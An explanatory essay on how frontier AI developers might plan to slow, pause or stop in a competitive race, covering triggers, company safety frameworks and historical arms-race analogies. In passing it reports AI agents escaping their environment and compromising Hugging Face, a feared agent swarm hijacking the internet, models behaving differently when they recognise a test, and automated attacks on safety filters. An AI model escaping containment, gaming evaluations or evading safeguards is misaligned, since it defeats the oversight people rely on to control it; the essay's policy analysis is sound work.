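# Exit strategies for AI developers in a race: planning when to stop or change course

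## What an exit strategy is and what it must contain

An exit strategy is a frontier AI developer's plan for when it will slow down, stop, step aside or otherwise change course, and for what it will do then. Frontier developers train AI models at or near the highest level of capability anyone has reached. Several say they are in a race, and in 2026 some of their leaders began to say it was going too fast. That July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described AI's builders as converging on the view that progress may soon make a slowdown necessary, which no company could risk starting alone.

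### The race in late 2026

A race is a competition in which each developer moves faster than it otherwise would because it fears a rival will get ahead. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, includes harm in its definition, describing developers or states that build and deploy AI rapidly for strategic or economic advantage, which raises the risk that they release unsafe systems. It is better to leave harm out of the definition, because whether a given race makes anyone careless is an empirical question. In the game behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who had fallen behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development, and participants also responded to what the opponent had just done. This is only a hint about how developers behave, because people playing a game are in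 a very different position from a company with a board and a safety team.

Anthropic and OpenAI are nearly tied for the lead. On November 26, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, rated their best public models equal, at about 174 on an index of general capability from the research group Epoch AI. Anthropic's revenue was running at $81 billion a year, and OpenAI's was heading for about $70 billion.

Google is close behind and can move quickly. On October 27, the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places on its index, with Google's best model at 50 against a top score of 58. Three weeks later, Google had a model at 60. The leaders had also advanced, and Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Yet Mantell and Stewart (2026), using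 Epoch's index, had already judged in *The Epoch Brief* that Google in October was the closest it had been to the frontier since February.

Chinese developers and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, trail the frontier by some months, though the size of the gap depends on the measure. Epoch AI put the average gap between Chinese and US models since 2023 at seven months, with a range of four to fourteen, though its data may stop at the end of 2025. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was 93 days behind the proprietary frontier on December 3, 2026. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a gap about twice as long on cybersecurity skills alone. When Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index, mostly around tests with private questions or answers, the gap it measured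 between open and closed models grew from 3 points to 12.

A lead is the time a developer is ahead of its nearest competitor, and the developer could use that time to be cautious without losing its place. On the figures above, Anthropic and OpenAI have almost no lead over each other and perhaps three to seven months over the best open-weight models. Those figures compare public models, but a company's true lead also depends on what it and its rivals haven't released. Parekh reports that OpenAI has an unreleased model that, on the company's own internal measure, is ahead of everything it has put on sale.

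### Danger, precautions and speed

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer says a model needs stronger safeguards. One example is the ability to guide someone with no training through making a biological weapon. Safeguards are the security, monitoring, training and access measures that reduce the risk from a model.

Anthropic, for instance, runs automated filters called classifiers against requests for help with biological weapons, and tests them by trying to get past them. Between April and September 2026, it offered bounties to people who could get past three generations of filter on eight questions. It also ran an automated attacker on the same 24 combinations of filter and question, and the attacker matched or beat the best human entry in every one. This took a day or two, while the bounties had taken weeks or months. Whether a safeguard is strong enough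 therefore depends on the attackers available at the time, and one that passes a test may be inadequate a few months later.

An exit strategy needs a trigger, an observable condition for which the plan calls for a stated action, such as ending a training run. A developer that crosses a capability threshold normally adds safeguards and continues, but the threshold can also serve as a trigger if the developer has committed to stop when the safeguards are not ready.

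Marginal risk is the risk one developer adds to the risk already created by the others. If three companies already sell a model that can help with a certain kind of cyberattack, a fourth similar model adds little, though one far more capable than the rest may add a lot. Four companies with similar models can each have a small marginal risk even when the total risk is large, because removing any one of them would leave the other three.

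Two more terms concern speed. A pause is a temporary halt to training, internal use or release of more capable models. Pacing is limiting how fast capabilities advance, without halting development, so that safety work can keep up; Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for it in September 2026. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, give the difference an exact form. In their model each of two firms chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). Meanwhile the level of capability that safety research and institutions can cope with, X, rises at a steady speed g, somewhere between 0 and 1. If A is the capability of the more advanced firm, the danger depends on the distance

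D = A − X.

The risk of disaster is zero until D rises above zero, after which it is positive and never falls as D grows. A firm that has reached X can pace by advancing at exactly speed g, which keeps D at zero.

Suppose one month of racing adds one unit of capability, and safety advances at a quarter of that speed (g = 1/4). A firm that starts level with X and races for a month ends up three quarters of a unit too far ahead (D = 3/4). It must then pause for D/g, or three months, for safety to catch up. A rival that was three months behind when the pause began, and raced throughout, would draw level just as the pause ended. The danger also continues after the pause begins, because the model that exceeded X still exists. These numbers are only an illustration, since nobody can measure g for real safety research and it surely is not constant.

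### If it wins, and if it has to stop

An exit strategy has two parts. The first is what the developer will do if it reaches its goal first, with rivals perhaps a year behind and still advancing. The essayist Gwern, in *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, challenges people who favour racing to state this part plainly. The second is what would make the developer stop before it wins.

It is easy to confuse a plan for winning with a plan for stopping, since both describe how the race ends for one company. A developer can have a fairly detailed account of what it would do after winning but no plan for stopping. For example, it might know how it would share the benefits of a safe and very powerful system, but not what evidence would convince it that the system it is about to train will not be safe.

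Clymer (2025), in *Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, covers both halves for an invented company called Magma, which cares only about preventing catastrophe and is within a few months of the frontier. Magma has three possible end points. It could safely hand its research over to AI systems at least as trustworthy and capable as its own staff. It could join a coordinated pause of more than about four months, the outcome Clymer most prefers. Or it could slow down alone and let others overtake it, which he calls self-destruction.

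Clymer advises Magma to build capabilities at close to full speed in the early period, because he thinks early models pose little extreme risk and slowing down would not lead others to do the same. His advice changes once AI makes AI software research about three times as fast, which is a step towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. At some point after that, he thinks, Magma should probably slow down a great deal. He finds it hard to say exactly when, so his plan is weakest on the timing of the exit, even though it is unusually full and is written for a company with no shareholders to please.

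### The range of exits

Closing the company is only the most drastic exit. In rough order of cost to the developer, the options are:

- Slowing: the developer goes on building more capable models but takes longer over each step, and moves people and computing power to safety work.
- Delaying a training run: it puts off the next large model until a stated condition holds.
- Withholding a finished model: it has already paid for the training and gives up the sales.
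- Halting development: it trains no more capable models, though it may go on selling the ones it has.
- Assisting a rival: it stops competing and puts its staff, research or computing power behind another developer's project.
- Closing the company: it ends the business altogether.

The order is only rough, since a year's delay to a training run could easily cost more than a two-week halt. Companies can also apply an exit to part of their work. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development in the summer of 2026 after its AI agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

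Cost to the company is also a poor guide to how much danger an exit removes. A developer that withholds a finished model from customers may still use it internally, and someone may still steal it. A developer that halts development but keeps selling its existing products still has an income, but does not reduce the risk from those products. Readers discussing *A frontier AI company should shut down*, an essay that argues for the costliest exit, raised this option as an alternative to closing.

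The options become steadily harder to reverse down the list. A company can restart a delayed training run in a day, but it has little to go back to once it has given its research to a rival or dismissed its staff.

### What a complete plan needs

*A frontier AI company should shut down* raises three questions for anyone who thinks a safety-minded company should close under some circumstances, but not yet: what those circumstances are, how anyone will know when they have arrived, and why anyone should believe the company will follow through. The same questions apply to less drastic exits, and a plan that answered them would still have gaps.

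Take an invented developer, Alder, which is three months ahead of its nearest rival, Birch. A complete plan for Alder has seven parts.

| Part of the plan | Alder's version |
|---|---|
| A reason for racing that could prove false | Birch protects its models badly, so it would be dangerous for Birch to be in front |
| Triggers | An Alder model can do most of the work of Alder's researchers, and outside testers have not confirmed that the safeguards hold |
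| A person or body able to act | The head of safety can stop training, and only the full board can reverse the order |
| A defined action | Within two days, Alder stops training more capable models and stops using the newest one internally |
| A use for the time gained | Most of the computing power goes to a list of safety problems drawn up beforehand |
| Conditions for resuming | The testers confirm the safeguards; if they have not done so after three months, the board meets to choose a further exit |
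| A reason for others to believe the plan | Alder publishes it and lets outside assessors see whether training has stopped |

If an exit strategy leaves out the reason for racing, Alder may keep racing after that reason no longer applies. Birch might fix its security or run out of money, and nobody at Alder would have the job of noticing. The strategy must state the reason specifically enough that evidence could show it no longer holds. In September 2026, Axios reported that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had said America cannot pause "because the Chinese won't pause". Whether China would pause can be investigated. Bessent added that if China pulled ahead, nothing else would matter, and it is hard to think of evidence that would count against that claim.

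Without triggers, Alder's managers would have to recognise the moment to stop when it came. Each model is only somewhat more capable than the one before, so no moment stands out. The managers would start arguing about whether to stop when a model was already finished and customers were asking for it.

An exit strategy must also give someone the power to act when a clear trigger is met. Otherwise, the head of safety might write a memo while the chief executive is busy raising money, and the training run could finish in four weeks, a week before the next board meeting. Some companies have at least named the people responsible. For example, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Existential Safety Strategy* (2025) notes that Anthropic's policy gives internal oversight to a Responsible Scaling Officer and the board. Naming an officer settles who should speak up, but that person could still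 lose the argument.

A plan can fail without anyone breaking a promise if it describes the action vaguely. For example, everyone at Alder might agree to "pause", but the sales team thinks this means pausing the release, the research team goes on training, and engineers keep using the new model to write code for its successor.

Now suppose Alder stops properly but has no plan for using the time. Three months later, its safety team is the same size and working on the same problems. Birch has caught up, and Alder has gained little from stopping. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, waiting is enough because safety improves at a fixed rate whatever the firms do, but a real developer would be unwise to count on safety improving that way.

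If Alder's plan leaves out the conditions for resuming, its staff and investors can see before the pause begins that they are being asked to accept a halt with no defined end, which gives them a strong reason to dispute that the trigger has been met. Once the pause has begun, Birch's next release is most likely to end it, even though that release has no bearing on whether Alder's model is safe.

Finally, Birch has to believe Alder. If Birch thinks Alder is bluffing or training in secret, it has no reason to ease off. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms' internal capabilities stay hidden for a time, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival can respond. A plan meant only to guide the company's own decisions can do without this part. Clymer made that choice for Magma, describing his plan as a rough playbook that is not meant to be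 enforceable or to let a company justify its actions in public. But Alder wants its stop to change what Birch does, so it has to give Birch evidence it can check.

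## Checking whether the reason for racing still holds

Alder, the invented developer, races because its rival Birch protects its models badly. Real developers usually make a longer argument with four premises: a rival will build the system anyway, the rival would handle it worse, being first gives lasting influence, and the developer can do the work safely enough. A developer can check each premise separately, and its next step should depend on which one has failed.

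### Evidence against the premises

A developer may be racing because it believes that a rival will build the system whatever anyone else does. *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) lists evidence that could show whether a rival is sprinting: leading researchers who stop publishing, the location and use of computing power, government spending on particular projects, and whatever spies can learn. If there is no sign of a sprint, the developer has more time than it thought and should slow down.

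The rival may be racing only because the developer is. The developer can't find this out by watching, because it only sees how the rival behaves under pressure, but it might find out by openly slowing down for a while. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes a pause that could serve as this test. One company stops capability research on its own terms, moves staff to products and to alignment (the work of making AI systems do what people intend), and resumes training if nobody follows. Irving also warns that companies tend not to act on ambiguous strategic evidence, and a rival's response to a pause could easily be ambiguous.

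A developer can easily believe without evidence that a rival would handle the system worse, because two companies can each believe this about the other. Vitalik (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, asks what follows if most conflicts look like this, with both sides having equally good grounds for thinking they are right. A developer can test the belief by comparing its security, incidents and results on the same outside tests with the rival's. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. If the rival turns out to be about as careful, the developer may still have commercial reasons to beat it but no safety reason, and should be willing to come second.

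Being first might give a company lasting influence over how others behave. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that responsible practices can succeed and rivals copy them to compete for staff and customers. He says this works better when the company is leading, though he concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. A footnote adds that it still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) picks up this last point in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He thinks Anthropic's "top" is far too low to justify speeding up the race, particularly when a company can set an example from second place. Developers can check whether rivals copy good practices from companies that are behind. If rivals do, a developer can give up first place and keep much of its influence.

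*Three Points About AI Safety* (Decker, 2026), a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, gives a different reason for wanting to be ahead. Decker thinks a company needs a lead and some market power to take precautions, because they require money and time. He expects that if the leaders paused, trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks. On this argument, a lead is valuable only if the developer uses it to take precautions, so a developer that has been ahead for a year without ever delaying anything for safety has a weak case for needing its lead.

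### What a winner would do with its lead

The essay *'Winning' AI Arms Races* applies the premise about lasting influence to states. Gwern grants that the United States could reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, a year or at most two before China, but argues that winning would show every other country that AGI is possible and reveal a good deal about how to build it. Those countries would then have an urgent reason to copy or steal it. Unless the winner did something decisive in that year or two, it would still face rival AGIs, probably sooner than if it had not raced.

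Gwern lists some things the winner might do, and none of them is attractive:

- It could hack the rival's AI programmes on a huge scale. A company has no authority to attack another country's laboratories, so this is an option for governments at most, and it would have to keep working for years without starting a war.
- It could seek an international ban on rival AGIs, backed by air strikes. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years after 1945 and did not get international control of them. Belfield blames a lack of American interest as well as Stalin's distrust.
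- It could share or license the technology to buy the rival off. This might calm the race, but it hands the system to the rival that was supposed to handle it badly.
- It could do nothing and enjoy a year of economic growth above 10%. Once the rival deploys its own systems, the winner is richer but no safer.

Gwern calls asking the AGI for a plan an unserious answer, because the only workable plans it could offer may be ones the winner is unwilling to carry out. Gwern also asks who would make the choice. A company's founders might intend to share their system and then find that a government wants something different.

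The most serious gap in the argument is that recursive self-improvement might make a one-year lead grow instead of shrink. But the leading developer would have to let the process run at full speed to stay ahead, and Amodei says it would be dangerous for any company to let it run without human involvement.

A better answer is for the winner to use its lead for work that still helps after the rival catches up. Amodei expects well-directed AI to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly. For example, a developer could use a year's lead to find and repair flaws in widely used software, and the repairs would outlast the lead. Gwern's argument is therefore too strong if it means that no short lead is worth having, but it holds for any developer that hasn't decided how to use one.

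Developers could also use the lead to do safety research. In November 2026 the essayist Scott Alexander defended a version of this, which he called "plan C", in a post arguing against "SURA" ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"). Vitalik summarises plan C in four steps. Companies that take alignment seriously widen their lead. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree among themselves to pause. They then put all their effort into making one system safe, and they release it at the last moment before less careful companies catch up.

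Vitalik objects that this plan is in practice the same as openly seeking dominance, because in both plans the people who think of themselves as good accelerate first. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's reply that his first choice is a pause by everyone, including governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. Alexander accepted that the companies might fail to agree to pause.

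Plan C at least has an answer to "then what?", but it depends on the companies recognising the dangerous point before they pass it. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has enough of a lead to pause for long without the other, and even together they could pause for only a few months. The plan also leaves open what the safe system would do once the less safe ones arrived.

### The bomb project after Germany dropped out

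Gwern thinks the leaders of the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build an atomic bomb, should have asked "then what?" once it was clear that they had no real rival. Many of the scientists had joined because they feared Hitler would get the bomb first. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, thought of a bomb in February 1939, after his experiments showed that splitting uranium atoms released neutrons that could split more of them. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he recalls trying to put the idea out of his mind because he thought scientists should not work on weapons of mass destruction. Germany's rapid conquest of Poland that September persuaded him to work on one.

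Rotblat reasoned that if Britain also had a bomb, it could deter Hitler from using one. Miller (2005), in *Leaving the Manhatten Project*, reproduces the passage of Rotblat's 1985 article "Leaving the bomb project" in which he explains that he never meant anyone to use the bomb, even against Germany. By 1985 he thought his reasoning about deterrence was foolish, because Hitler's last order from his bunker would very likely have been to destroy London, whatever happened to Germany in return.

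The fear was reasonable at first. But in June 1942 the German leadership decided against a full bomb programme, because its experts expected the work to take three or four years and the war needed the materials and workers elsewhere. Physicists on the American side were most worried at around the same time. The historian Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?*, shows how slowly the news reached them and how long the doubts lasted:

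| Date | What the Allies believed |
|---|---|
| June 1942 | The physicist Arthur Compton, with no intelligence to go on, warns that Germany could be dropping atomic bombs in 1943 |
| End of 1943 | British intelligence concludes that the German programme is going nowhere |
| January 1944 | General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project, agrees that a German bomb is unlikely but won't accept this as final |
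| February 1944 | Henry Stimson, the US secretary of war, tells congressmen that America is "probably in a race" |
| June 1944 | Stimson speaks of the race with Germany in the past tense |
| November 1944 | Samuel Goudsmit, scientific head of a mission to inspect German laboratories, concludes that Germany has no bomb and is not likely to have one soon |
| Spring 1945 | The capture of German scientists and materials removes the remaining doubt |

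Groves wanted every sign of a German bomb programme explained away before he would disregard the threat. That standard is very hard to meet, because intelligence officers who find no bomb project may have missed it. It also suited him, since even a remote possibility of a German bomb could justify almost any amount of further work. If the project's leaders had decided in 1942 how much evidence would be enough, Groves would have found it harder to keep demanding more.

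Rotblat reached Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where scientists designed the bomb, in early 1944. He saw at once how much effort the Americans needed even with their resources intact, and doubted that Germany could match it. He stayed because he couldn't rule out that the Germans had found a shortcut. *Rotblat Account*, a long extract from the 1985 article, describes his shock that March when Groves remarked over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then doing most of the fighting against Germany. Talks with the physicist Niels Bohr also made him worry about an arms race after the war.

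A visit in October from James Chadwick, the head of the British team, settled it. Rotblat told the historian Martin Sherwin in 1989 that Chadwick had intelligence that the Germans were not working on a bomb (*Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, National Museum of Nuclear Science & History). Rotblat wrote that with this news "the whole purpose of my being in Los Alamos ceased to be", and he asked to leave.

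The security service answered with a thick file accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He could show that much of it was invented, because the agents had included dates that were easy to check. The intelligence chief admitted that the file was worthless but still forbade him to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. He and Chadwick agreed to give the partly true explanation that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left behind in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944.

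According to Holdren in *Retrospective*, no other scientist left the project on moral grounds. Rotblat thought the most common reason for staying was curiosity. After years of calculations, people wanted to see whether the bomb would work, and they put off debating its use until after the test. Some believed the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers. In his view, though, most scientists had no moral qualms and were content to let others decide what to do with their work.

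Rotblat may also have had better information than most of his colleagues. He told Sherwin that Chadwick often shared intelligence with him before other people knew of it, though a reader of Belfield's essay argued that Rotblat acted on facts that everyone at Los Alamos had. That difference in information would make it easier to understand why his colleagues didn't leave in October 1944, but it doesn't explain why they stayed after Germany surrendered in May 1945, when the new reasons for building the bomb had replaced the old one.

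Wellerstein describes the change as gradual. The Allies began by building a deterrent against Germany and ended with a weapon to use on Japan, which had no bomb. An AI developer's purpose could drift too, for example from keeping a careless rival out of the lead to protecting its own revenue, without anyone choosing the new purpose. Setting a date to review the reason for racing would at least make the developer notice the change.

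Forty years later, Rotblat wrote that he could not guarantee that he would behave differently in a similar situation.

### A missile gap that did not exist

Belfield discusses the bomb alongside the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched the Sputnik satellite in October. In November, an official American study, the Gaither Report, warned that the Soviets were pulling ahead in missiles. The US Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviets to have several hundred by 1960 or 1961, perhaps enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground. Daniel Ellsberg was then a young analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute working for the Air Force. He worked seventy-hour weeks on the problem and didn't join the pension plan because he doubted he would live to collect it.

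In June 1961 a new intelligence estimate put the Soviet force at four missiles, all at one site, while the United States had about forty. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had boasted of turning out missiles "like sausages", but his government had decided in 1958 not to build them in large numbers. Ellsberg concluded that he had spent years on an imaginary threat and had made the real danger worse. Belfield thinks the American sprint may have brought the build-up of these missiles forward by about five years.

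Secrecy helped the mistake last. The US Army and Navy had doubted the gap, but others sidelined their views, and officials classified the 1961 estimate above top secret. Belfield advises experts to be wary when someone tells them they are in a race and that the evidence is too secret to discuss.

A rival's bluff could be even more effective in AI. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, a later Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article on the same two cases, cites the AI expert Missy Cummings, who argues that a country can fake AI advances fairly easily and so lead others to spend heavily on copying something that does not exist. Testing the models a rival sells only partly checks its claims.

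### Hindsight and real races

Readers of Belfield's essay raised several objections, and he accepted much of what they said. One argued that the essay relied on hindsight, because in 1942 nobody could rule out a Nazi bomb, and the consequences would have been so terrible that even a modest chance of one justified the Manhattan Project. Belfield agreed that the scientists were arguably right to start, and that the decisions of 1957 to 1959 were also defensible. He was more troubled that the build-ups continued after better information arrived in 1944 and 1961.

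A developer who was right to race under uncertainty may be wrong to continue in the same way after the uncertainty has shrunk. For example, a one-in-ten chance of a German bomb might have justified the Manhattan Project, but it doesn't follow that a one-in-a-thousand chance would have.

Another reader pointed out that Belfield had chosen two cases that suited his warning. Intelligence services also make the opposite mistake. American officials expected the Soviet Union to need ten years to build an atomic bomb, but it took four, with the help of spies. Belfield replied that he was offering a cautionary tale and had not tried to find out which mistake is more common. His cases therefore can't show how likely a particular race is to be imaginary.

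They also fit the AI industry of late 2026 less well than that of 2022, when he wrote. Anthropic and OpenAI can see each other's products and are competing, so neither is likely to discover that the other dropped out years ago. The uncertain parts of the case for racing are now whether a rival would slow down if the developer did, whether that rival is less careful, and whether anyone can do the work safely.

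### "We would stop"

In his November 2026 essay, Amodei, the head of a leading developer, wrote that pausing AI development was neither feasible nor desirable. He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and AI can be built safely. After the third he added in brackets, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

Taken literally, this is a strong promise. It has no exception for what rivals do, so Anthropic would stop even if China carried on. But the belief, as worded, is very hard to disprove, because when one method of making AI safe fails, it is always possible that another would work. It would be more useful to test the belief that Anthropic's safety methods are good enough for the next model it intends to train, because evidence could count against that within months.

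Amodei thinks the risk depends on how carefully a company trains a model, how well it can see what is going on inside the model, and whether it will hold the model back when something looks wrong. If he is right, more care should produce safer models. It would count against this view if serious failures stayed as common while Anthropic spent more on preventing them, or if a fix that worked on one model failed on a more capable one. Researchers could also plant a known flaw in a model and see whether the company's inspection tools find it. Repeated failures of this kind would be a good reason to stop training stronger models until the methods improved, though they would not prove that safe AI is impossible.

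Evidence has already changed Amodei's mind once. In September he said he wanted to slow down because AI was speeding up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. It would be useful to know in advance what kind of incident would persuade him to stop rather than just slow down, since a company can interpret almost any failure afterwards as a reason to be more careful next time.

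Critics think Amodei puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts without argument that careful work can make the risks very small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog who knows the Grand Canyon is near but not where the edge is. Such a driver should stop without waiting for proof that the edge is just ahead. Decker would reject the comparison, because he sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone for at least three years.

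The disagreement is partly about how much warning there will be. If dangerous behaviour shows up in weak models first, a developer can wait for evidence of danger and still stop in time. If a model can seem safe until it is powerful enough to do great harm, a lack of failures proves little, and the developer should continue only while it has positive evidence that its safeguards work. Nobody knows which is true, and I would not want a company to rely on the first. Amodei's condition relies on it, because Anthropic would continue until it believes that safety is unachievable. Groves similarly continued until nobody could doubt that Germany had no bomb.

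The "we" in Amodei's sentence also leaves the judgement with Anthropic, whose leaders would be giving up one of the fastest-growing businesses in the world if they stopped. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei also disclosed a delay to training, so the company will accept some losses for the sake of caution, but a delay gives up far less than stopping would. Compton's warning in 1942 was apparently sincere, and it also helped him get the faster bomb programme he wanted. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outside assessors with ongoing, employee-like access who are to report incidents and help assess whether its models are aligned. They could tell the company that its methods were failing, but Amodei has not given them the job of deciding when it should stop believing in those methods.

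## Triggers: what would tell a developer to slow down or stop

A trigger is a condition that people can observe, unlike Amodei's condition for stopping, which depends on what Anthropic's leaders come to believe. Developers usually write triggers as if-then commitments, in which the developer takes a stated action if a model shows a stated capability and the safeguards fall short.

### The if-then form

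In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky, then a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, described commitments that take effect if a model has a specified capability. In his main example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must make sure that consumers can't easily get such help from it, and must delay release or even development until it has done so.

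Karnofsky thought if-then commitments would let people agree on a plan while disagreeing about the danger. Someone who expects no model to have the specified capability for twenty years can still sign, because the commitment requires almost nothing until a model passes the test for it. The weakness is that a developer may continue if either the model lacks the capability or the safeguards are good enough, and the developer usually gathers the evidence on both.

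Companies were making such promises before Karnofsky's paper. Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023, according to the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). In May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to publish thresholds at which the risk from a model would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below them. That promise has no exception for what competitors do, but each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether it has crossed them.

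### What a trigger can watch for

Most triggers are capabilities. Testers give a model tasks, such as reproducing a piece of research, and the developer acts if the model succeeds. Testers can run these tasks before release, and even partway through training, so the developer can act early.

A trigger based on test results stops working when the tests become too easy. By early 2026, Anthropic's models had reached the top of most of its tests of autonomous work. Its conclusion about how far they could automate research therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In May, METR (2026) judged that the evidence did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion. It objected to the survey's small sample and framing, and it thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility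 that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it. In August, Anthropic again rated the risk "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about that rating, notes that the company was less confident this time because its best task-based tests no longer distinguished between models.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concedes that this may be more common than the company believes.

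Developers can avoid acting on a capability trigger by changing it. Anthropic at first required stronger safeguards for models that could replicate and adapt without human help. In October 2024 it made this ability a "checkpoint", which leads only to more testing and faster preparation, because it had decided that such models did not need the stronger safeguards. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects that whenever a model crosses a threshold but seems harmless, labs will modify the threshold. Some of these changes will be right, since the early thresholds were guesses about models nobody had built, but thresholds can't make a developer stop if it changes them whenever a model reaches them.

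A missing safeguard can also be a trigger. Developers can test safeguards before release by attacking them, as Anthropic does with its bounties, so they can find a problem in time if they look for it. Anthropic disclosed in August that one of its filters against chemical and biological misuse had had a gap for eleven months without the company noticing, so a trigger tied to that filter would not have gone off during that time.

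Safeguard triggers are also easy to dispute because "adequate" is a matter of judgement. Anthropic used to publish lists of the controls that a future model would need. It found the lists too rigid and now asks for a strong argument that the risk is low. This makes sense when nobody knows which controls will work, but it gives outsiders much less to check. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that two developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

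An incident is the hardest trigger to deny, and usually comes last. Companies find incidents in their logs and through reports from staff, customers or victims, but they can miss one if nobody reads the logs. If the failure happens during a test, the warning can still come before serious harm. People will argue about what an incident means, perhaps saying that one company was careless or that the damage was too small to matter.

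The remaining kind of trigger is a rate of progress. A developer can track how fast its models improve and act when the pace passes a set level, even if it doesn't know which dangerous ability will come next or nobody has written a test for it. But a change in pace only shows up over several models, so a trigger based on measurement fires late, and one based on a forecast depends on the forecaster's judgment. People can also dispute the result in many ways, because someone has to choose the baseline period, which models to count and how to explain the change.

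### What the frameworks would halt

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025), Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (2025), Meta's Frontier AI Framework (2025) and xAI's Risk Management Framework (2025) each provide for some form of halt. Companies revise these documents often, so the table gives the date of each version.

| Company and version | Condition | What must halt |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A model rates "High" in a tracked area such as cybersecurity, and safeguards fall short | Release |
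| | A model rates "Critical" | Further development, until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A model reaches a "critical capability level" | General release, until a company body accepts the argument that it is safe; for some research abilities, large-scale internal use as well |
| Meta, February 2025 | A model would significantly help someone carry out a catastrophic attack | Release |
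| | A model would uniquely enable such an attack | Development |
| xAI, August 2025 | Running a system would materially and unjustifiably raise the chance of a catastrophe | That system, temporarily |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | AI doubles the pace of progress, or could replace all the company's researchers | Nothing automatically |

OpenAI and Meta have made the clearest promises to halt development, but both promises apply only at the highest risk level, when a very dangerous model already exists or nearly does. Meta's condition is particularly hard to meet because the model must "uniquely" enable an attack, which rules out any attack that a competitor's model on the market already makes possible.

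Google DeepMind mainly restricts deployment, so it could keep training a model's successor even after the model crossed a critical level. xAI's shutdown clause is closer to an emergency measure for when a catastrophe is already becoming likely. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge to pause. It now promises delay only in certain situations that depend on competitors, though it says it would "strongly consider" pausing in others.

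OpenAI and Anthropic also differ on automated research. OpenAI's "Critical" level for self-improvement includes a case where AI produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains this pace for several months. OpenAI must then halt development. Anthropic acts when progress reaches twice the earlier pace, but does not have to halt. A company following OpenAI's rule would get no warning from this measure until progress was extremely fast, while Anthropic's rule would give an earlier warning but require less in response.

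### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic would cross its threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubled for reasons probably related to AI doing the research.

The company explains "double" with an example. Suppose that in a normal year it uses three times as much computing power as the year before, and its algorithms become three times as efficient. The two gains multiply, so the effective scale-up is

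3 × 3 = 9.

A company that normally scales up 9-fold a year would scale up 9 × 9 = 81-fold at double the pace, because it would make two years of progress in one. Doubling 9 to get 18 would be a common mistake. At k times the normal pace, the yearly scale-up is 9^k.

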